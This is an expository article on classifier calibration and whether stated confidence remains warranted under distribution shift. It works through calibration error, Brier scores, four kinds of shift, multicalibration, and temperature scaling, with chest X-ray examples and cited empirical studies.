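# Calibration and warranted confidence of classifiers under distribution shift

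## What calibration measures and what a change of distribution is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an email or a medical scan, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, and people act on those probabilities. For example, a hospital might let software clear every chest X-ray that it classifies as healthy with probability 0.99 and send the others to a radiologist. This rule is reliable only if the probability is accurate. If about 99 in 100 of the cleared X-rays do show healthy lungs, the classifier is calibrated at that level, meaning that its stated probability matches how often it is right.

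Weather forecasters were measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, decades before machine learning became a field. They measured it on cases whose outcomes they already knew, as everyone still does. Classifiers are mostly used on other cases, such as patients at another hospital or emails written next year. When the population a classifier is used on differs from the one that supplied its training data, researchers call the difference distribution shift. How far calibration on the first population justifies confidence in predictions about the second is partly a statistical problem and partly an old problem in epistemology about what it takes for a belief to have support.

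### Confidence and held-out data

A neural network that classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy computes one raw score for each class. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2.2 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy become probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The softmax guarantees that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, but not that the classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9.

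Developers fit such a network to labelled films, which they treat as random draws from a population called the training distribution. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual split of the films into a training set for fitting the network's parameters, a validation set for monitoring the fitting, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. Developers hold films back because a network chosen for doing well on certain films will look better on those films than it is. The success rate on films that played no part in the choice is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future films, provided the future films come from the same distribution, a condition that *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) stresses. The estimate becomes less reliable if a team returns to the same test set after every revision, because the team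 is then in effect using that set to choose the network.

Calibration can differ greatly between the data a classifier was fitted to and held-out data. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 pictures and tracked it throughout training. Early on, the classifier made many mistakes, but its confidence was close to its accuracy on both the training pictures and new ones. Later it fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, and its confidence was near 100% for most pictures. That confidence was accurate on the training pictures, but on new pictures the calibration error rose until it nearly equalled the error rate, because a classifier that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate.

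Neural networks therefore differ in whether they are calibrated on held-out data. Carrell and colleagues note that a 2005 study found them reasonably calibrated, while Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the deeper networks of their day overconfident, and a 2021 study found the newest ones calibrated again. All three findings are for test data from the training distribution.

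### Calibration error and the Brier score

The formal definition in Guo and colleagues is short. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence c between 0 and 1,

P(the predicted label is correct | confidence = c) = c.

A calibrated classifier is expected to be right on 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8. The P in the definition is a probability over a population of cases, so calibration is always relative to a population, even when nobody names it. A single case therefore can neither confirm nor refute calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, and that the test is a long run of days with that forecast.

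The definition also covers only the predicted label. With three or more classes, a classifier's top prediction can be correct exactly as often as its confidence indicates, even if the probabilities it assigns to the other classes are inaccurate. Silva Filho and colleagues call this weaker property confidence calibration and distinguish it from multiclass calibration, where the whole list of probabilities must match the observed frequencies. Below, "calibration" means confidence calibration unless a stronger property is named.

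The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the number overall. Suppose the X-ray classifier makes 100 predictions on held-out films, at only two levels of confidence.

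| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.05 (too confident) |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 (not confident enough) |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced an older measure, the Brier score, for grading weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 when the label is right and 0.81 when it is wrong; at 0.6, it is 0.16 or 0.36. For the hundred predictions, the squared differences add up to 51 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36 = 17, so the Brier score is 0.17. Many authors sum the squared differences over all the classes, which gives a scale from 0 to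 2, so their figures are not comparable with this one. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. In the first row of the table the true frequency is 0.85, so stating 0.9 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the average score for that row.

That extra cost is one of the two parts into which the Brier score divides. For a classifier with a limited set of confidence levels, *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the split as

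Brier score = Σ (n_b / n) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ (n_b / n) × accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b).

The first sum is the calibration term, 0.0025. The second is the refinement term, 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1675. Together they give a loss of 0.17. Relabelling the two levels as 0.85 and 0.65 would remove the first term and leave the second unchanged. The refinement term falls only if the classifier sorts the films better, into groups in which its predictions are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In this example, almost all of the loss comes from poor sorting, which the ECE does not measure.

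A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without using the films at all. Suppose 77% of the films in the population show healthy lungs, and a program outputs "healthy, 0.77" every time. It is right 77% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it never finds a case of pneumonia. Its Brier score is 0.77 × 0.23, about 0.177, slightly worse than the 0.17 of the miscalibrated classifier in the table, so ECE and the Brier score rank the two classifiers in opposite orders. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that one should test a forecaster's expertise by the Brier score, because anyone can make the calibration score arbitrarily small.

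Ranking methods by calibration error alone can also mislead in practice. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method of adjusting probabilities that earlier researchers had ranked best on that basis. Averaged over seven image classifiers on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, the method cut measured miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths of a Brier point), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. The gain in calibration was partly a product of the measure, which checks each class separately. By a stricter definition that considers all the class probabilities together, the adjusted classifiers were badly calibrated.

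A second weakness of the ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all hundred predictions from the table go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.77. The ECE drops from 0.05 to 0.01 with no change in the classifier, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. Narrow bins can inflate the ECE because they hold few predictions. In a bin of ten predictions, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidence 0.8 will show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance, and these gaps don't cancel across bins because the ECE counts every gap as positive.

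The choice of bins matters for real systems because their confidences often cluster at a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Most ratings sat at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator is guaranteed to converge on the true value of the squared version of the error without assumptions about the data. Most publications still report the ECE. A small difference in ECE between two classifiers, or between two hospitals, is weak evidence unless it persists when the bins change. The ECE is best read alongside the Brier score, which needs bins only when it is split into components.

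### Four ways a population can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution, p, and the distribution of the population in which the classifier is used, q. In what follows, x is an input and y is its true label. Different kinds of shift do different kinds of damage, and four of them can affect the X-ray classifier.

Suppose first that a neighbouring hospital with older patients adopts the classifier. Old scars and enlarged hearts, rare in the training films, are now common. If films that look the same still carry the same chance of pneumonia as before, this is covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, p(x) ≠ q(x), but the probability of each label given the input does not, p(y|x) = q(y|x).

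A new scanner is harder to classify. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, list it among the common causes of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues put it in a separate category because the patients' anatomy is the same and only the image of it differs. One argument supports a separate category. If the new machine renders healthy tissue a little brighter, a healthy lung may look like a diseased one did on the old machine. The probability of the label given the image has then changed, whereas covariate shift assumes it stays fixed.

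Suppose an epidemic reaches the first hospital, and pneumonia goes from one film in ten to one in three, while films of pneumonia patients look the same as before. This is label shift, in which the class frequencies change, p(y) ≠ q(y), but the appearance of each class does not, p(x|y) = q(x|y). The same faint shadow is now pneumonia more often than it used to be. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, uses almost the same example to show why a hospital might need to estimate the new frequency and adjust its probabilities to it. If the epidemic comes from a new virus that leaves different marks on the lung, p(x|y) changes too, and this is no longer pure label shift.

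Under concept shift, the relation between film and diagnosis itself changes, so that p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x) even if the patients stay the same. For example, the hospital may adopt stricter diagnostic criteria, so that films with a faint shadow that used to count as pneumonia now count as healthy. Label shift also changes this probability, but only because the frequencies of the diagnoses change. Concept shift can also have natural causes. Grote and colleagues mention that COVID-19 mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Abdelsamea and colleagues regard concept shift as the most severe of the shifts they treat, since what the classifier learned is now out of date. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy short of relabelling at least some of the data, unless one can assume something about how the labels changed.

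Finally, a classifier that labels chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy may receive one from a patient who has a collapsed lung but no pneumonia, so neither label is correct. This is semantic shift, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines as new inputs whose classes have no overlap with the training classes. The softmax still divides a probability of 1 between the two labels, so the classifier's confidence is at least 0.5 even though neither label warrants any. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for detecting such inputs, holds that the classifier should not make a prediction for them.

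Terminology varies between papers. That survey uses "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and label, which is called concept shift here. An input is out-of-distribution, in the broad sense, if it comes from any population other than the training distribution, whether or not its class is new.

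The four kinds of change can also occur together in practice. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on two public collections of chest X-rays that differ in scanners, patients and disease frequency. Such mixtures matter because the right correction depends on what has changed. Light corrections for a new disease frequency assume that nothing else has changed, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out. But a change of scanner can affect a classifier's outputs in much the same way, so a hospital may be unable to tell from the outputs alone which change has happened.

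### The question of warrant

Suppose the X-ray classifier was well calibrated on held-out films from the first hospital. At the second hospital, it labels a film as pneumonia with confidence 0.9, and the patient does have pneumonia. But the evidence for the 0.9 is how often such predictions were correct at the first hospital, and this can't be checked again on the new films because they come without confirmed diagnoses. Abdelsamea and colleagues warn that a pneumonia classifier may rely on marks left by the imaging device, which are unrelated to the disease. If the classifier relied on a mark that was correlated with pneumonia at the first hospital but not at the second, it reached the right label by luck.

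A prediction is warranted when the way the classifier produced it supports its confidence. Philosophers disagree about what that takes. According to the survey by Grote and colleagues, Vandenburgh requires a model to register the right features and to stay accurate in circumstances that might have arisen, whereas Buijsman requires only reliability across a local range of cases similar to the one at hand. What reliability means for a degree of belief is also an open question. *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, by Dunn, compares two rival readings, calibration and closeness to the truth. When a calibrated classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to a case from a changed population, the open questions are what supports that confidence and what distinguishes a warranted answer from a merely correct one.

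## Why calibration on one population need not hold on another

A calibrated confidence describes an average. If a pneumonia classifier is right on 80% of the X-rays it labels with confidence 0.8, some of those X-rays may still be much harder to read than others. Another hospital may send it the same kinds of X-ray in different proportions. Its accuracy at that confidence can then change, even though the classifier and the chance of pneumonia for each kind of X-ray stay the same.

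### The mix of inputs at one confidence level

Let r(x) be the chance that the classifier's label is right on input x. Among the inputs that receive confidence s, accuracy in the training distribution p is

accuracy at s = Σ p(x | s) × r(x),

where p(x | s) is the share of input x among them. Calibration requires this average to equal s but does not fix any individual r(x).

Half of the films with confidence 0.8 might be sharp, with the classifier right on 95% of them, and half blurred, with it right on 65%. Accuracy at this level is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80, so the classifier is calibrated there. At a hospital where only 10% of these films are sharp, accuracy is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, but the classifier still gives a confidence of 0.8, so it is overconfident. With 90% sharp films, it would be right 92% of the time and therefore underconfident. Accuracy stays between 65% and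 95% for any mix of the two kinds, so the spread of r(x) within a level limits how much a new mix can harm calibration.

A classifier's calibration is less affected by a change in the mix of inputs if its confidence better separates easy inputs from hard ones. If it gave sharp films 0.95 and blurred films 0.65, both confidence levels would still match its accuracy in any mix of the two. Both classifiers have an ECE of zero on the original films, but the better separation would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.14.

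A new population may also change how many films the classifier rates at each confidence level. This change alone can lower accuracy but does not harm calibration, so a drop in accuracy is not by itself evidence of lost calibration. For example, if a hospital sends more films that the classifier rates at 0.6 and fewer that it rates at 0.9, overall accuracy falls, but the classifier can still be right on 60% of the films it rates at 0.6.

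*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives an exact condition based on the averaging argument. Under covariate shift, calibration stays the same if and only if the average true probability of each label, among inputs with the same stated probabilities, is equal in the two populations. This can hold even when the inputs change a great deal. In the paper's example, each input is a number drawn from a bell curve centred at −0.5 in the old population and at 0.5 in the new one. The classifier's output and the true probability are both symmetric around zero, so inputs of −1 and 1 have the same score and the same chance of being right, and moving weight from one to the other leaves calibration unchanged. Existing errors also carry over. At both −1 and 1, the classifier states 0.75 where the true probability is 0.5, so it is equally wrong in both populations. The paper also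 builds a training method on this condition.

The condition concerns one particular shift, and a developer rarely knows which shift is coming. A calibrated classifier stays calibrated under every change in the proportions of familiar inputs only if r(x) is the same for all inputs at a given confidence level. If r(x) varied, a mix with more of the inputs on which it is low would break calibration. This requirement is demanding with two classes, because r(x) must equal the stated confidence on every film, so the classifier must give the true probability of pneumonia given the film, p(y|x). Such a classifier stays calibrated under covariate shift, which does not change p(y|x). With three or more classes, only the probability of the predicted label has to be correct.

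The other extreme is the program that outputs "healthy, 0.77" for every film, which any change in the share of healthy patients makes miscalibrated. Held-out data cannot easily show where a real classifier lies between these extremes, because each film is labeled with a diagnosis rather than a probability.

### When the class frequencies change

Label shift defeats even a classifier that gives the true p(y|x), because p(y|x) depends on how common each class is. Bayes' rule shows how. Written for the odds of pneumonia (class 1) against healthy (class 0), it is

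p(1|x) / p(0|x) = [p(x|1) / p(x|0)] × [p(1) / p(0)].

The first factor on the right compares how often each class produces a film like x. Label shift leaves that factor unchanged and replaces only the second, the odds of pneumonia before anyone has looked at the film. Hence

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

In a population where half the patients have pneumonia, a film with a calibrated pneumonia probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are 1, so the evidence in the film multiplies them by 4. In a population where 5% of patients have pneumonia, the prior odds are 1/19, so the film's odds become 4/19, a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17. Counting films gives the same answer. Of 100 films at this level in the first population, 80 showed pneumonia and 20 did not. In the second, pneumonia films are a tenth as common and films without pneumonia are 1.9 times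 as common, so the counts become 8 and 38, and 8/46 is about 0.17.

The correction can change the label as well as the confidence. This film should now be labelled healthy, with confidence 0.83. If an epidemic raises the share of films showing pneumonia from one in ten to one in three, the odds of pneumonia rise by a factor of 4.5. A film's pneumonia probability of 0.2 should then become 0.53, and its label should change from healthy to pneumonia.

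This works even if the classifier does not give the true p(y|x). As Moreo points out, if each class looks the same as before, any score computed from the films also has the same distribution within each class as before. Bayes' rule therefore applies to the score as it does to the film. One formula with two class frequencies corrects every confidence level, provided that the scores were calibrated to begin with and that the hospital knows or can estimate the new frequencies.

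Calibrating a classifier before correcting its odds matters in practice. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, simulated a miscalibrated classifier whose positive class fell from 50% to 10% of cases. They had 1,000 labelled cases from the old population and 100 from the new one. Correcting the odds without first recalibrating gave a Brier score of 0.035, and recalibrating on the old cases without correcting the odds gave 0.029. Doing both gave 0.013. Recalibrating from scratch on the 100 new cases gave the worst score, 0.060, mainly because there were only enough cases for a coarse set of confidence levels. The combined method used the new labels only to estimate the two class frequencies, which 100 cases are enough to do fairly well.

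### Changes that reweighting cannot describe

Covariate shift and label shift each preserve part of the old relation between film and diagnosis. Concept shift can change that relation without changing the films. Of 100 films that the classifier labels as pneumonia with confidence 0.8, 80 count as pneumonia under the old diagnostic criteria. If stricter criteria reclassify 20 of those 80 as healthy, accuracy falls to 60% while confidence stays at 0.8. Detecting the change requires new diagnoses, because the films and the classifier's outputs are the same as before, as is any statistic computed from them.

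Semantic shift adds inputs on which r(x) is zero. If a quarter of the films at the 0.8 level come from patients with a collapsed lung and no pneumonia, and the rest are as before, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 would restore calibration on average, but 0.6 is too low for the familiar films, and any confidence in either label is too high for the collapsed lungs. For the latter, correcting the odds between the two labels does not help, because it only moves probability from one wrong label to the other.

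### Calibration within many subgroups

Since a calibrated level can hide a mix of easy and hard films, one remedy is to require calibration within subgroups too. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for reasons of fairness and called it multicalibration. A lender might give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability matches the community's average, it is calibrated for the community but far too low for the members who could afford the loan. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, within a small tolerance, at every level inside every group. The groups may overlap, so one film can belong to "women", "over 70" and "blurred". If the collection includes the sharp films and the blurred films,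 a multicalibrated classifier cannot give 0.8 to both.

The true probabilities meet this requirement for any collection of groups. But requiring it for all possible groups would mean requiring perfect predictions, which can't be learned from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to fairly large groups that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, can pick out. Their algorithm searches for a group and a predicted probability at which the predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats. The number of labelled examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The search can still be slow, because in the worst case it is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats guessing on noisy labels whenever the permitted rules include a good one.

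Multicalibration matters under distribution shift because a new mix of inputs is a reweighting of the old one. Each input has an importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common it is in the new population. In the example of the two kinds of film, sharp films have weight 0.2 and blurred films 1.8. At the 0.8 confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the new population is a weighted sum of the gaps among sharp and blurred films, so if both gaps are zero, the sum is zero whatever the weights. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) state the general condition in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. They let a "group" be any function that assigns weights to inputs. If the collection of groups includes the actual w(x), a classifier that is multicalibrated on the old population stays calibrated on the new one.

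In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, applied the idea to estimating averages, such as a death rate, in populations that differ from the one with labelled data. The standard method, propensity score reweighting, involves modelling how the new population differs from the old one and reweighting the old data to match, so each new population needs its own model. Kim and colleagues proved that a single predictor, fitted to the old data alone, can do nearly as well for many populations at once if it is multicalibrated for all the weightings that the reweighting models can express. Its error exceeds that of reweighting by at most the remaining multicalibration error plus a term for how badly the models fit the actual shift. They call this property universal adaptability.

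One study tested multicalibration on two US health surveys with different mixes of age and ethnicity. In the first, 27.7% of the adults died within 15 years, and in the second 17.6%, so using the first survey's rate to estimate the second's gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity reweighting with one model for the whole survey cut the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary machine-learning predictor cut it to 1.1, and the same predictor after multicalibration cut it to 0.5. But for people aged 18 to 24, reweighting was almost exact and the multicalibrated predictor was off by 1.8 points. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites this work and a 2025 study as evidence that multicalibrated predictors match and often beat reweighting, both overall and within subgroups.

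This protection is stronger than ordinary calibration, but narrower than the word "universal" suggests. The main theorem of Kim and colleagues uses a weaker property, multiaccuracy, which requires errors to cancel within each group but not at each level of confidence. Multiaccuracy protects the estimate of the overall death rate, but does not ensure that 80% of people with a stated risk of 0.8 die. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to prediction and uncertainty quantification, still under covariate shift.

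The groups used for multicalibration also have to match the shift, so a developer who chooses them is in effect guessing which shifts will occur. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout while artificially exaggerating the difference between two samples of Americans. A predictor they had multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a decision tree also described the shift, but made considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic model, a smooth function of the same variables.

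Concept shift, a change in p(y|x), is harder still to handle. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to groups that depend on the label as well as the input, so that the weights can describe such a change. A classifier that is multicalibrated for the right weights stays approximately calibrated in each of the new populations, but a useful classifier of this kind may not exist. The true p(y|x) of the old population no longer qualifies automatically, and no classifier can satisfy some collections of groups. For example, if one of the "groups" is the label itself, the classifier would have to predict every label with certainty, which is impossible when the labels are noisy. Where a solution exists, it relies on a summary of the input whose relation to the label is the same in all the populations, and it may have to ignore information that is useful in only some of them.

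### Two worlds with the same films

All these repairs depend on the assumption that something stayed the same between the two populations. A hospital cannot verify this assumption, or do without it, by using unlabelled films from its own patients, even if it has plenty of them.

A simplified example is a classifier that relies only on a faint shadow, which appears on 40% of pneumonia films and 10% of healthy ones. At the first hospital, half the patients have pneumonia. The classifier outputs "pneumonia, 0.8" for a film with a shadow and "healthy, 0.6" for a film without one, and it is calibrated at both levels. Shadows are rarer at the second hospital, which could be due to either covariate shift or label shift. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 films.

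| | First hospital | Second hospital, covariate shift | Second hospital, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films with a shadow | 250 | 115 | 115 |
| Of these, pneumonia | 200 (80%) | 92 (80%) | 20 (17%) |
| Films without a shadow | 750 | 885 | 885 |
| Of these, healthy | 450 (60%) | 531 (60%) | 855 (97%) |

The hospital sees 115 films with a shadow and 885 without one under either kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the old confidences are still correct, and 446 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Under label shift, only 50 do, and the confidence for a film with a shadow should be 0.17 instead of 0.8. Whether a program keeps the 0.8 or changes it to 0.17, it will be badly wrong under one of the two shifts. A million more unlabelled films would not help, because the two cases differ only in the diagnoses.

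Suppose an analyst has perfect knowledge of the old population, including its labels, and of the inputs in the new one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the analyst can still determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new population only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possibility for the new probabilities of each label given the input. If two possibilities remain, they disagree on some inputs, and one can construct a classifier that, on those inputs, chooses a label that is likelier under the first possibility than under the second. That classifier's accuracy differs between the two possibilities, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which one is real.

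Covariate shift meets this requirement if every input possible in the new population was also possible in the old one. Label shift also meets it if the classes look different enough from one another. Knowing only that one of the two shifts has occurred is not enough, as the table shows.

The analyst also cannot avoid the problem by estimating class frequencies or accuracy instead. Moreo proved that, for two classes, calibrating a classifier on a new population, estimating that population's class frequencies and predicting the classifier's accuracy there are equivalent problems, meaning that a perfect method for one would solve the other two. For example, a program that could find the true share of pneumonia cases in any set of films could find it among the films with a score of 0.8, and that share is the calibrated probability for that score.

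The assumption therefore has to come from outside the films, such as from knowledge of causes. Moreo associates covariate shift with problems in which the input causes the label, and label shift with those in which the label causes the input. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the film, so label shift is the more plausible starting point in an epidemic, provided that nothing else changed.

An assumption that often holds roughly can still be useful. Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method that sets a confidence threshold on the old data so that the share of cases above it equals the accuracy there. The method then predicts that accuracy on the new data will equal the share of cases above the same threshold. Across a range of image and text data sets, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. They also proved that the method must fail on some shifts,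 and unlabelled data are not always enough to identify which ones.

Even when the covariate shift assumption is correct, it may be too weak to ensure that calibration carries over. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied programs that learn from labelled data from an old population and unlabelled data from a new one. One of their examples places twelve points on a line, alternating between the two populations. The six old points have label 0, and the six new points have label 1. The populations share no points, so the labels don't contradict the covariate shift assumption, and the two sets of inputs can be made as close as one likes by reducing the spacing. The permitted classifiers are thresholds, which give label 1 to everything left of a cut-off and label 0 to the rest. A threshold that labels every old point correctly, with confidence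 1, is perfectly calibrated on the old population but wrong on at least five of the six new points.

The example resembles medical imaging in one respect. No two X-rays are identical, so knowing that p(y|x) has not changed helps with a new film only if similar films tend to have similar diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, without labels from the new population, no learning algorithm can guarantee success from covariate shift and similar input distributions alone. Covariate shift and the existence of a simple classifier that does well on both populations are not enough either. Earlier work had shown that similar input distributions and such a classifier together limit the error, but confirming that a classifier does well on both populations requires labels from the new one.

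These theorems concern error rates in the worst case. They show that adaptation cannot be assumed safe, but they do not imply that it usually fails. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the old examples to resemble the new population greatly improves the learned classifier in one problem and ruins it in the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two populations are related, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of that data can be unlabelled.

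## How far calibration decays, and what recalibration without new data restores

Developers often have to release a classifier without knowing where people will use it. They then have labelled data only from the training distribution, and no adjustment based on those data can guarantee calibration elsewhere. But if the classifier is overconfident everywhere, they can measure part of the excess confidence on held-out data, and removing that part also lowers the calibration error in other populations. This correction does not remove any error that the shift itself adds.

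### Adjusting confidence after training

Much of the excess confidence comes from training. Developers usually train a network to minimise log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label, averaged over the training examples. Once the network classifies almost all of these examples correctly, the loss can fall much further only if confidence rises. Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its probabilities on test pictures became worse, as measured by log loss, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

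Post-hoc recalibration adjusts a trained network's confidences without retraining it. The most common method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. It divides every raw score by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(scores / T).

Scores of 2.2 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy give a confidence of 0.90. Dividing both scores by a temperature T of 2 gives 1.1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.75. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest score remains the largest, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

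To choose T, the developer computes the log loss on held-out labelled data at different temperatures and keeps the temperature with the lowest loss. Suppose 100 held-out films all receive the scores 2.2 and 0, and 75 of them show pneumonia. The average log loss is 0.65 at T = 1, 0.56 at T = 2 and 0.59 at T = 4. The best temperature is 2, at which confidence matches accuracy. Real films have many different scores, so a single temperature can only be a compromise between them.

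Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions at that level, but never gives a higher confidence a lower corrected value. Suppose a classifier makes equally many predictions at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and is right on 60%, 75% and 71% of them. Isotonic regression maps 0.7 to 0.60. Accuracy is lower at 0.9 than at 0.8, so it merges these two levels and maps both to their average accuracy, 0.73. Isotonic regression needs more data because it estimates each corrected value from only some of the predictions. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective method, although it fits only one number.

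They also assumed that the training, fitting and test data came from the same distribution. Suppose that at a second hospital only 60 of every 100 films with the scores 2.2 and 0 show pneumonia. The recalibrated classifier still gives them a confidence of 0.75. Temperature scaling has reduced the error on these films from 0.30 to 0.15 by removing the overconfidence measured at the first hospital. Removing the rest would take a temperature of about 5.4, and the first hospital's films provide no evidence for that value.

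### How much calibration is lost

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested many methods under distribution shift. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), they found that post-hoc calibration "falls short" while ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, keep their calibration. Minderer and colleagues reported more favourable results for newer networks in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) cites that work for the finding that large pretrained networks are better calibrated and hold up better under shift.

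In their own experiments, Su and colleagues tested networks on new varieties of familiar classes. In the largest experiment, they trained the networks to sort photographs into 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi. The training pictures covered 383 narrower types, and the test pictures included 3,872 other types from the same categories, so every test picture still had a correct label. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

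| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 0.910 | 0.934 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| New types | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.217 | 0.178 |

Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on the new types, but average confidence fell by only 11. Temperature scaling removed less than a fifth of the resulting calibration error. The network had been almost calibrated on familiar types, so the fitted temperature was only about 1.2.

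In a second test, a network sorted photographs of plants and animals into 25 biological orders, with half of the species in each order missing from the training data. Here the network was already overconfident on familiar species, with an ECE of 0.103. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature of 1.65, cut the ECE on new species from 0.193 to 0.083. It thus helped more where more of the overconfidence was already visible in held-out data. Vector scaling, a more flexible variant, transferred less well in some tests. On one set of animal pictures, it left an ECE of 0.253 on new types, compared with 0.196 for temperature scaling.

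A temperature fitted directly to the new types closed most of the gap. But using it would require labelled pictures of those types and a way to recognise which inputs belong to them.

For the same loss of accuracy, the networks' confidence fell more when image quality was poor than when the content was unfamiliar. Su and colleagues also blurred or otherwise degraded the familiar pictures until accuracy fell by as much as it did on new types. Averaged over four data sets, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the degraded pictures and 9.9 on the new types. The variety of the training data mattered too. Dogs, with 117 types in training, stayed calibrated on new types, while categories with few training types became the most overconfident.

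On most of the data sets, the chance that a correct prediction received a higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on new types. Recalibration also cannot reverse this drop if it changes the confidences but keeps their order.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a harsher test on satellite images. They compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its features. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images, then added simulated cloud at five levels of severity.

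By the third level, average accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling slightly raised average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the encoders trained on ordinary photographs. On clear images, the two groups had ECEs of only 0.034 and 0.038, so the method had almost no overconfidence to correct there. At the heaviest level, average accuracy was 0.15 and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

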